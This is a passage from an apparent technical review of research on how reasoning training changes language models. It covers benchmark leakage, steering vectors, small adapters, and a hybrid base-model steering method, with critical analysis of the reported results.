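The results most exposed to leakage come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Li, Zou and Liu compared selected and random problems on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC, and the model could complete a large share of the questions in all three. The MATH-500 gains from entropy minimisation and one-problem RLVR may also reflect leakage, although *Mirage or Method?* found that training on one problem also produced a large gain on puzzles that the model had apparently not memorised.

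The s1 and LIMO experiments used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues did not test. It has probably memorized much of MATH-500 too, because larger Qwen3 base models completed more of the questions exactly, with the share rising from 21.8% at 4 billion parameters to 43.6% at 14 billion. But s1.1 and the first LIMO model solved about half of AIME 2025, which took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so recall of the exam can't explain those scores. s1.1 solved only two more problems on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025, so leakage probably added little to its 2024 score.

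Gandhi and colleagues' work on problem-solving habits is even less likely to be affected by test problems seen in pretraining, because a game like Countdown can use new numbers. Wang and Zhou's results on branching came from PaLM-2 and Mistral-7B, so the evidence about Qwen doesn't apply to them, but those models may still have seen GSM8K.

Leakage can also hide real progress. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning has less room to show an improvement when the base model's score is already inflated. In measures of gap recovered, leakage can distort the scores of the base model, the intervention and the reasoning model by different amounts. This matters for Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, since that model could complete 16.7% of the 2024 questions exactly and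 none of the 2025 ones. It also matters for Venhoff and colleagues' steering experiments, which use Qwen2.5-32B and MATH-500.

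## Steering vectors and small adapters that change reasoning behaviour

Training with random rewards changes every parameter of a model, which makes it hard to tell which change raised the score. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged and adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it generates text. If this were enough to start long reasoning, the model would presumably have already had most of the capabilities needed for it.

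### How steering works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 28 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. For each token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to that list:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the list after layer $l$. $a_l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m_l$ comes from the MLP, a block that processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token. The numbers at any point in this process are called the model's activations.

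Researchers have found that some concepts and behaviours correspond roughly to directions in this space of numbers. The usual way to find one is the difference of means. They collect texts $D_+$ that show a behaviour and texts $D_-$ that don't, run the model on both, and subtract the average activations at one layer:

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) - \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p)$$

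The result $u$ is the steering vector. During generation, the software replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. For example, if activations had only two numbers and averaged (4, 1) on texts with backtracking and (1, 2) on the others, the vector would be (3, −1). At a strength of 0.5, the software would add (1.5, −0.5) to the activations. A negative strength pushes the model away from the behaviour.

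Steering too weakly has no visible effect, and steering too strongly disrupts the model's output. Steering strengths from different experiments aren't comparable, because some researchers scale the vector to a length of 1 and others to the average length of the model's activations.

### First attempts without reasoning training

GLoRE was one of the first attempts to bring out long reasoning this way. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on two instruction-tuned models in *Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They computed the difference between the mean activations, at a middle layer, for long reasoning traces and ordinary short solutions to the same mathematics problems. They added this vector at the first token with a strength of 0.1, then rescaled the result to the activation's original length. For each question, GLoRE also adds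 a second vector, which is the average of the stored activations for ordinary solutions to the eight most similar questions.

| Model and method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "Let's think step by step" | 72.8% | 13.3% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 74.8% | 23.3% | 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GLoRE | 76.2% | 26.7% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, "Let's think step by step" | 48.2% | 3.3% | 20.2% |
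| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 50.2% | 13.3% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GLoRE | 51.6% | 16.7% | 30.3% |

The long-reasoning vector accounts for only part of these gains. Without the second vector, Qwen scored 74.2% on MATH-500, just 1.4 points higher than with the prompt. With only the second vector, which comes entirely from short solutions, it scored 73.4%.

Tang and colleagues also plotted the activations and found that long and short solutions form separate clusters, which they take as evidence that long reasoning is a general ability encoded in the model. The plot supports only a weaker conclusion, that the model represents the two kinds of text differently when it processes them. A model could do this without being able to produce long reasoning.

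Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, worked with true base models. They multiplied the activations of about 150 MLP neurons instead of adding a vector to the residual stream. They found these neurons by comparing 160 pairs of solutions, each with one correct, reflective solution over 1,000 tokens long and one wrong, unreflective, shorter solution. More than half of the neurons that responded differently to the two kinds of solution were in the last layer.

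Amplifying the neurons did not reliably produce self-reflection, so the method also inserts "wait" after any sentence with at least five digits, then leaves the next four sentences alone. In reasoning traces, the activations jump after "wait" and then fade. Zhao and colleagues imitate this by multiplying each activation by $1 + \alpha f(t)$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since "wait" and, for Qwen2.5-7B,

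$$f(t) = 0.17 - 0.033\,\log(t - 0.997)$$

With natural logarithms and their scaling factor of 4, this multiplies the activations by about 2.4 on the first token after "wait" and by 1.4 on the tenth.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Average tokens | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 328 | 68.0% | 382 |
| Insert "wait" | 66.0% | 377 | 64.0% | 424 |
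| Constant amplification | 69.2% | 329 | 64.2% | 381 |
| Both | 66.4% | 385 | 62.6% | 417 |
| "Wait" with fading amplification | 72.0% | 369 | 76.0% | 441 |

Inserting "wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy in both models, so the gains depend on the fading schedule. Qwen2.5-7B answered 14 more of the 500 questions correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained more, but it reached 72.2% with only a suitable prompt format in Wu, Zhang and colleagues' contamination study.

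The share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with reflective phrases rose from 10.2% to 49.4%, but this count includes the word "wait", which the method inserts. The steered answers averaged only 369 and 441 tokens, so they aren't long chains of thought in the usual sense. The experiment shows a modest gain in accuracy from a few short checks.

### Steering a model that already reasons

Steering has much clearer effects on models that already have reasoning training. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, June 2025) studied DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned to reason from R1's traces. GPT-4o labelled each sentence in the models' reasoning by its function. The distilled models used a larger share of their sentences than ordinary models did to express uncertainty, test examples and backtrack (abandon one approach for another).

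They then computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour, using the labelled passages and the token just before each one. To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector at each layer would change the model's next-token probabilities, and picked the layer with the largest effect, which was layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector made its behaviour more common and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer, in distilled models built on both Qwen and Llama.

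These results show that a reasoning model has something like an internal control for how much it backtracks. They don't show whether that control existed before reasoning training or whether more backtracking improves the model's answers.

### A backtracking direction in the base model

The next month, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for a backtracking direction in a base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They also studied the distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from it. The distilled model wrote reasoning traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran both models on these traces and computed a backtracking vector from each model's activations at layer 10. The vectors worked best when computed from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually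 at the start of the previous sentence.

The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Their effects depended on which model received them:

| Source of the vector | Added to the distilled model | Added to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's activations | More backtracking | No backtracking |
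| Distilled model's activations | More backtracking | No backtracking |

The first column is good evidence of a shared representation, because a direction found in the base model's activations made the distilled model backtrack, even though the base model had no reasoning training. This vector has no significant overlap with the direction that the model converts into the word "wait", so it does not simply make that word more likely. It also had a much larger effect than control vectors, such as one computed from ordinary deductive steps. Ward and colleagues suggest that it represents a more abstract concept that the two models use differently.

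The second column is evidence against the simplest form of the elicitation view. If the base model already knew how to backtrack and only lacked a trigger, adding the vector should have made it backtrack. Instead, the base model seems to have the input to backtracking but not the connection from that input to the behaviour, and DeepSeek's fine-tuning seems to have built that connection. On this account, reasoning training adds something, but much less than if it started from nothing.

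This result may not generalise far. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", which would miss any reconsidering a base model did in other words. They also studied only one pair of models, and Llama models have responded weakly to several other small interventions. The direction was active in much of the text, even where there was no backtracking, so it is probably one of several signals involved. Constant steering throughout the answer is also a crude test, and later experiments that steered a base model only at selected moments had more success.

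### Vectors learned by reinforcement learning

A difference of means depends on which texts researchers choose to compare. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, learned the vectors instead. They froze all of a model's parameters, added one vector per layer, starting at zero, and trained only these vectors with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows results on 500 MATH problems after training on 12,000 others. The first three models listed are base models.

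| Model | Untrained | Steering vectors only | Full reinforcement learning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 92% |

The low starting scores exaggerate these recoveries. Zhao and colleagues measured the same Qwen2.5-1.5B at 15.6% on MATH-500, ten times the starting score here. Scores this low probably reflect answer format, which also explained much of the gain from training on a single problem.

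In a follow-up study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its scores over six mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model scored 14.3% when sampling at a temperature of 1 and 24.8% with greedy decoding. With one vector per layer it reached 42.9%, against 43.8% for full reinforcement learning, both at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding alone therefore improved the untrained model by 10.5 points, more than a third of the 28.6-point gain from the vectors.

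They also used reinforcement learning to train a single vector at one layer at a time. The last-layer vector closed about half of the gap to full training. Because no later layer processes it, it can only make some next tokens more likely than others, and it mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Putting "To" at the start of the untrained model's answer raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the word it made more likely was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

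Vectors at earlier layers did better, and the best single layer reached about 40%. They changed the final activations in a different direction from the last-layer vector, so they weren't just producing its effect indirectly. The vector at the second-to-last layer, for example, also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may discourage the model from ending its answer too soon.

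Vectors often kept some of their effect in related models. Those trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the instruction-tuned version 55% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the same instruction-tuned model worse. Models in the same family don't necessarily use a direction in the same way, which fits the results on backtracking.

### Rank-1 adapters and what a parameter count shows

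A steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the model is writing. LoRA, a common method for cheap fine-tuning, can make the addition depend on the input. It leaves a layer's weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains a small correction to it. In the smallest version, rank 1, the correction consists of two vectors, $u$ and $v$:

$$W' = W + u v^{\top}$$

For an input $x$, a rank-1 adapter changes the layer's output by $u\,(v \cdot x)$. The change is always along the direction $u$, and its size depends on how closely the input matches $v$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that adapters of this kind recover 73–90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning.

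Percentages like this mean little without the starting score. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for example, already had 91% of its final MATH-500 score before Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned it on s1K. A percentage of the gap between the starting and final scores would be much stronger evidence than the same percentage of the final score.

A small percentage of trained parameters can still be a lot of data. In the November 2025 version of their first paper, Sinii and colleagues report that the steering vectors make up about 0.0016% of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, or roughly 130,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is about 260 kilobytes, as much data as the text of a short novel. By comparison, choosing one of ten first tokens adds 3.3 bits. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on LIMO's 817 examples while training only 1.51% of its parameters, and it scored 90.2%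 on MATH-500, against 91.6% with full fine-tuning. But 1.51% of 32 billion is about 480 million numbers, far more than it would take to store all 817 solutions.

A small number of trained parameters limits how much new information the training can have stored. It does not measure how much computation was needed to find the right values, and each training step in the follow-up study used 2,048 sampled answers. It also does not measure how much the model's behaviour changed, since a small adjustment in the right place can redirect a whole answer.

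What a steering vector or adapter can do matters more than its size. Sinii and colleagues base their conclusion on the "working assumption" that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. This is plausible because the vector is the same for every problem and the original weights do all the calculation. It isn't certain, because later layers respond nonlinearly to their inputs, so the vector could produce a combination of features that never occurs in the untrained model. A rank-1 adapter is less constrained than a steering vector, since it can learn which inputs to act on. Both results make it unlikely that reinforcement learning taught these models much new mathematics, but it may have taught them new habits.

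### How reliable the vectors are

In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) questioned how well the standard recipe captures a behaviour. They examined 541 places where keywords such as "wait" suggested that DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had started to reflect, and had the model continue ten times from the text before each one. At 93.3% of the places, the model did not reliably reflect again, and on average it did so in only about one continuation in six. Most of the examples used to build such a vector therefore capture a moment when the model happened to reflect rather than a state that leads it to reflect.

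Their simple model treats the activation at each place as a shared behavioural direction $\delta$, present with probability $p$, plus content and noise. The average over many places then contains only $\bar{p}\,\delta$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability. With $\bar{p} = 0.167$, five sixths of the signal is lost while the noise remains. They fixed this by keeping only places where the model reflected in at least eight of ten continuations, and by removing directions related to the question's content.

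Zhuang and colleagues used the vector to make the model reflect less. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60.8% to 78.4%, compared with 73.4% for an earlier method that used every keyword match, and its answers became about a third shorter. Some of the gain probably came from more answers finishing within the 4,096-token limit. They say that reflection is hard to control with prompts, but asking the model to reflect less also raised accuracy, to 67.2%. The same vector raised the accuracy of two other reasoning models of the same size and architecture by 15.4 and 8.6 points.

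The finding also matters for the base-model experiments. Ward and colleagues identified backtracking with GPT-4o's labels instead of keywords, but they also took each event from a single run. This could have made their vector noisier and therefore too weak to affect the base model, even though it affected the distilled one.

Other methods decide when to steer during generation, instead of adding a single vector throughout. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, argue that averaging all examples into one vector erases the differences between ways of making progress. They store many vectors and check how uncertain the model is at the start of each reasoning step. If uncertainty is high, they choose a vector based on the model's current activations and add it throughout that step, more strongly when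 uncertainty is greater. On AIME 2025, this raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B, a model that already reasons at length, from 63.3% to 70.0%, and its pass@4 from 70.0% to 83.3%. He and Tang (2025), in *Learning to Ponder*, train a small controller to decide when to add a fixed vector, and report using 30–50% fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

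## A base model steered where a reasoning model disagrees with it

Ward and colleagues added a backtracking direction at every token. This affected the distilled model they studied but not its base model, possibly because the base model was steered at the wrong moments. Venhoff and colleagues had a base model write the answer while a reasoning model ran alongside it, and steered the base model only at tokens where the two models would have written different things.

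This hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning, but only about 11% of the gap for reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The paper's method, results and conclusion changed between its first version in October 2025 and its publication at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

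### Sorting sentences into kinds of step

The method needs a list of the kinds of step that make up a reasoning trace. Earlier studies had mostly drawn up such lists by reading traces, and Venhoff and colleagues wanted one that did not depend on what they expected to find. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few learned directions. The input $x$ is the reasoning model's activation, averaged over all the tokens in one sentence. The autoencoder computes

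$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, the error in the rebuilt activation. The list $z$ has one number per direction, and TopK sets all but the $K$ largest to zero. In the October version $K$ was 3, and the training data were 430,122 sentences that the reasoning models wrote in answer to 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects.

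These autoencoders had between 5 and 50 directions, so each direction had to stand for a broad kind of sentence. Autoencoders for language models usually have thousands of directions or more. A separate language model then read 200 sentences of each kind and named the kind. The names for the distilled Llama model include "Planning Next Steps", "Restating Given Data" and "Verifying Intermediate Steps". An example of the last kind is "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?"

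Venhoff and colleagues scored each list of sentence kinds on how reliably a language model could sort sentences with it, how well sentences fitted their kind, and how distinct the kinds were. They settled on 5 to 15 kinds for each reasoning model. The lists seem fairly solid. Human labels matched 14 of the 15 kinds for one model. When the team retrained that model's autoencoder five times from different random starting points, 93.3% of the directions matched between runs, compared with about 30% for large autoencoders.

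### One vector for each kind of step

The autoencoder's directions describe how sentences differ, and adding them to a model need not cause the corresponding behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues therefore trained a separate steering vector in the base model for each kind of step:

1. The reasoning model writes solutions to a mixed set of training problems. The base model reads the same text and predicts each next token.
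2. Wherever the two models' predictions differ, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activation to assign the position to a kind of step, $c$.
3. Training adjusts the vector $v_c$, and a small network that sets the steering strength $\alpha$, so that the steered base model predicts the token the reasoning model wrote.

At each such position the loss is

$$-\log P_{\text{base}}(t \mid h + \alpha v_c)$$

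where $t$ is the reasoning model's token and $h$ is the base model's activation about 37% of the way through its layers. If the base model gave $t$ a probability of 5% and steering raises this to 50%, the loss falls from 3.0 to 0.7.

The researchers trained three sets of vectors for each pair of models and, without using the benchmarks, kept the set that recovered the largest share of the gap on problems held back from training. The vectors are small. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 15 of them contain about 77,000 numbers in total, not counting the network that sets their strength.

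### How the hybrid writes an answer

At each token, the hybrid compares the two models' predictions. If they agree, it writes the predicted token. If they differ, the autoencoder picks the most active kind of step from the reasoning model's activation, the software adds the matching vector to the base model, and the base model writes the token it now predicts.

Suppose the base model has just written a value for $x$ and is about to start its final answer with "The", while the reasoning model would write "Wait". If the autoencoder classifies this as a verifying step, the hybrid adds the vector for verifying, and the base model might then write "Wait" or "Check", or it might still write "The". The hybrid never copies the reasoning model's token, whereas the token replacement that Zhang and colleagues tested later does. In the pairs trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered only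 about 5–12% of tokens.

### Recovery in nine pairs of models

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs on GSM8K, MATH-500 and a set of MATH problems found in neither their training data nor MATH-500. The four reasoning models trained only with reinforcement learning come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project that started from Qwen2.5 base models.

| Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered |
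|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 32B | Reinforcement learning | About 76% on average |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Distillation | Almost none |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama, 8B | Distillation | Almost none |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 14B and 32B | Distillation | About 15–20% |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning on demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | About 20% |

On MATH-500, for example, the base model in the 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero pair scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%. The gap recovered is

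$$\frac{81.8 - 61.1}{95.8 - 61.1} = \frac{20.7}{34.7} \approx 60\%$$

The hybrid therefore solved roughly 100 more of the 500 problems than the base model did, and about 70 fewer than the reasoning model.

The headline average of 76% for reinforcement learning covers all three benchmarks, but the 11% for the distilled pairs leaves out the additional MATH problems. Including them lowers the distilled average to about 8.5%, which makes the contrast slightly larger.

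Larger base models recovered more of the gap among the distilled pairs but less among the pairs trained with reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement-learning group, the 7B and 32B pairs recovered only about half of the gap on the two MATH sets. All twelve results for this group average 76%, so the other eight must average around 90%, which means that the two smallest models did considerably better than the larger ones did on MATH. The hybrid therefore explains the least about large reinforcement-learning models on harder problems, which are the ones that matter most. The two groups still differ clearly at 32 billion parameters, where all three pairs start from the same base model and only the Open-Reasoner-Zero pair recovers anywhere near half of the gap.

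Small models may be easier to reconstruct because reinforcement learning teaches them less that is new. Training on one problem helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model largely by getting it to finish its answers cleanly, and a few vectors could plausibly do the same. Venhoff and colleagues reduce the risk that this explains their gains by giving the base model and the hybrid identical prompts. In the October version, the prompt asked for a step-by-step explanation, so the gains come on top of what chain-of-thought prompting already elicits. But they used greedy decoding, which encourages repetition, and limited the base models to 2,048 tokens. They do not report how much of each gap comes from unfinished answers.

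### Four controls

Venhoff and colleagues also tested whether the hybrid needs all of its parts, using four altered versions:

- **Random category** steers at the usual positions with trained vectors, but picks the kind of step at random. It tests whether any of the trained vectors would do, in which case the autoencoder's sorting adds nothing.
- **Random vectors** replaces the trained directions with arbitrary ones. It tests whether the base model benefits from any disturbance at these moments, as it might if it were stuck in a loop.
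- **Magnitude only** keeps the strength of the steering without its learned content. It tests whether the network that sets the strength does most of the work.
- **Random positions** steers at places the reasoning model did not pick. It tests whether the amount of steering matters more than its timing.

The random-positions control bears most directly on the claim that reasoning models "learn when". The others mainly concern whether the vectors carry specific behaviours.

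The October version included two similar controls, and its numbers show why they matter. That version also had a general vector, which it used alongside the vectors for particular kinds of step. These are the MATH-500 results for Qwen2.5-32B, paired with QwQ-32B:

| Version | MATH-500 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
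| General vector and trained vectors, kind picked at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

Most of the hybrid's 21-point gain in this experiment did not depend on choosing the right skill at the right moment, because the general vector alone supplied 13.4 points. Choosing the right kind of step added 6.6 points over choosing at random, or 33 problems, which is too many to attribute to chance. Venhoff and colleagues had a language model compare answers with and without the general vector. Without it, the base model tended to write a terse numbered list and jump straight to formulas. With it, the model restated the problem, explained its method and checked intermediate results. They describe this difference as mostly stylistic, although checking intermediate results is also one of the reasoning skills that the other vectors are supposed to bring out.

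### How the claim changed

The 91% was the October version's best result, and the arithmetic is correct: 21.0 points out of a gap of 23.0. The 2026 version reports about 20% for the same pair of models, averaged over its benchmarks. The other pairs that appear in both versions also changed:

| Reasoning model | October 2025, MATH-500 | 2026, approximate average |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 17.7% | 0% |
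| Distilled Llama, 8B | 3.5% | 0% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 60.4% | 15–20% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 57.1% | 15–20% |
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% | 20% |

Part of the explanation is that the October version underestimated the reasoning models. It reported 86.4% for QwQ-32B on MATH-500, while the reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B all score about 96% in the 2026 version. Against a 96% target, the October hybrid would have recovered 64% of the gap instead of 91%. The base scores were also inconsistent, with Qwen2.5-32B at 59.4% on MATH-500 in one row of the October tables and 63.4% in another.

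The method also changed. In October, the hybrid tried several steering strengths at each steered position, and the reasoning model picked the resulting token to which it assigned the highest probability. For Qwen2.5-32B, there were six strengths, and the hybrid steered an average of 98 tokens per MATH-500 problem. The reasoning model's picks could therefore have supplied up to $98 \times \log_2 6 \approx 250$ bits per problem, compared with 3.3 bits in CoT-decoding.

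For the smaller models, the October version reports results with both a narrow and a wide range of settings. Widening the range to 50 combinations raised MATH-500 accuracy by 3.6 points for the 1.5B model, 7.2 for Llama and 6.0 for the 14B model. Some of this gain probably came from the gentler strengths in the wide range, but one would also expect a gain if the reasoning model were helping to pick the answer. In the 2026 version, the trained network sets the strength instead, so the reasoning model can no longer help pick the answer in this way.

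Venhoff and colleagues have reversed their conclusion about distillation. In October, they suggested that it might mainly teach smaller models when to use their existing reasoning strategies, the role they also gave reinforcement learning. In the lay summary of the 2026 paper, they write that imitating an expert model taught "genuinely new skills".

QwQ-32B also moved between groups. The October version treated it as a model trained with reinforcement learning, and an earlier ICML abstract by Venhoff and colleagues counts five such models and four distilled ones, with no separate category for QwQ. The final version has four of each and one "mixed" model, QwQ. "Mixed" is a reasonable description of how Alibaba trained it, but the change affects the headline result. With QwQ in the reinforcement-learning group, that group's average recovery would be about 65% instead of 76%.

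### What the reasoning model contributes

The hybrid supports the first half of the paper's title, that base models know how to reason, better than it supports the second half. A "verifying" vector might lead the base model to start a check, but it can't specify which number to test or what the check should find. The base model works these out itself, in text where the two models would have written the same token at least 88% of the time in the reinforcement-learning pairs. Venhoff and colleagues point out that with only 5 to 15 vectors, the hybrid can't succeed by storing answers.

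The "when" is harder to interpret because the hybrid doesn't learn it. The reasoning model runs at every token to decide when to steer, so this takes more computation than running the reasoning model alone. Deciding that a line needs checking may require noticing that something is wrong with it, which is arguably part of knowing how to reason. A fairer test of the claim would replace the reasoning model with a small classifier that sees only the base model's activations. If the hybrid still did well, the timing would be simple enough for the base model to learn with little training.

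High recovery is also hard to interpret. If steering always led the base model to the reasoning model's preferred token, the hybrid would write exactly what the reasoning model writes under greedy decoding and recover the whole gap. The training objective pushes the vectors towards this outcome. High recovery could therefore mean that the vectors activate reasoning skills, or just that the base model already ranked the reasoning model's tokens near the top and they needed only a small increase in probability.

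Other evidence suggests that the reasoning model's preferred tokens usually rank near the top of the base model's choices. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changes the choice at only 1–3% of token positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain, and that the new token was on average the base model's second choice and always among its top five. This fits the view that reinforcement learning selects among options the base model already has, though those options need not be "skills" such as verifying or backtracking. The comparison also covers only one token at a time, and a long sequence of second choices can lead to a solution that the base model would almost never write on its own.

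The steering vectors that Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained closed most of the gap without a reasoning model to decide when to steer, though the starting scores were very low. If constant steering is enough, the base model can work out much of the timing itself, and reinforcement learning may add something closer to a general change in disposition than a set of rules about when to do what.

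### Whether distillation adds new skills

Venhoff and colleagues conclude by elimination that the vectors must be the cause of the distilled models' low recovery, because the base model doesn't have the behaviours that distillation produced. They note that the distilled models and those trained with reinforcement learning reach similar accuracy at similar sizes, and that the autoencoders sort both kinds of trace equally well. The training loss also ended much lower for the pairs trained with reinforcement learning than for the distilled ones, with QwQ in between. They present this as an independent finding, but the loss comes from training the same vectors that the hybrids use, and vectors that fit badly would be expected to steer badly too.

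Low recovery could also have causes other than missing skills. The loss rewards the base model for predicting the reasoning model's exact next token, so it penalizes unfamiliar wording as much as unfamiliar reasoning. R1's traces have a distinctive conversational style, with openings such as "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out", which distilled models copy. A base model might well be able to check a calculation but be unlikely to introduce the check in R1's words. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations gives the model no teacher's style to copy, so the wording would stay closer to the base model's own.

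Length may matter as well. If the hybrids had the same 2,048-token limit as the base models, those that wrote at length like R1 would often have reached the limit before answering. Even the October hybrids, which did better with distilled models, averaged only about 300 to 1,640 tokens per answer. They gained accuracy but did not produce the chains of thousands of tokens that distinguish reasoning models.

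The October results are the best reason not to conclude from low recovery alone that the base model lacks a skill. With a different way of training and choosing the steering, the 14B and 32B distilled pairs recovered more than half of the gap on MATH-500. That figure was probably too high, because the reasoning model helped choose the tokens, but it shows that recovery depends heavily on the method. The claim that distillation adds something is easier to believe, since the choice of teacher changed the s1 model's scores a great deal. It is unclear whether distillation adds new skills or the teacher's habits and phrasing.

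The distilled Llama model is the one for which Ward and colleagues could not make the base model backtrack. If bad timing had been the only obstacle, steering at the right moments should have helped, but the 2026 hybrid recovered almost none of the gap for this pair. That fits Ward and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning built a connection the base model did not have. The October hybrid recovered only 3.5% of the gap on MATH-500 but 36.8% on GSM8K, where it raised accuracy from 37.8% to 54.6%, although the reasoning model was helping to choose the tokens.

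### Outside checks and the choice of tasks

There has been little independent testing. Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report for ‘Base Models Know How to Reason’*, tried to reproduce the October results for the smallest distilled pair on GSM8K. He trained all the vectors, and the loss fell as expected in the three cases he describes, but he had run only ten problems when he wrote the report. The automatic checker marked several correct hybrid answers wrong because of their format. When he read the answers himself, he found that the hybrid had solved six of the ten, the same number as the base model.

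This pair was a poor test of recovery anyway, because the base model scored higher on GSM8K in the October paper (83.8%) than the reasoning model did (80.8%), leaving no gap to recover. Nasvytis's experience with the checker is more informative. The October paper does not describe how answers were judged, and its code allows either a language model or a simple search for the final number. On a benchmark where many answers differ mainly in presentation, that choice could change the size of the gap.

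The benchmarks also limit how far the result generalizes to reinforcement learning as a whole. Qwen2.5-32B already solved 61% of MATH-500, so it could presumably already use most of the methods that the problems require. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes the effect of reinforcement learning as "highly contingent" on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. Where the base model already succeeds, reinforcement learning mainly improves its selection among behaviours it already has, but near that limit it may produce new behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues did not test on AIME problems or on the logic puzzles where one-problem training failed, which are more likely to require new methods.

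Qwen2.5 models have probably memorised part of MATH-500, which further complicates the results. The additional MATH problems don't solve this, because they come from the same public collection and Venhoff and colleagues only kept them out of their own training data. If steering at the right moment helps a model recall a memorised solution, that recall would be mistaken for reasoning skill.

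## Two fixed opening tokens and the training data behind them

Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid needs a reasoning model at every token to decide when to steer the base model. The method in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026) fixes only the first two tokens of each answer. Sophie Wang, Amil Dravid and colleagues made Olmo-3-7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI, start every answer with a full stop and blank line, then the word "Okay". Its pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) scored 75%. Wang and colleagues then edited the model's training data and gave the word "Chicken" the same effect.

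Chain-of-thought decoding picks a first token separately for each problem. An opening cue stays the same for every problem and benchmark.

### Finding a cue without an answer key

The full stop belongs to the cue because Olmo's prompt ends in an unfinished sentence, which the base model usually completes first. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found the cue in four steps:

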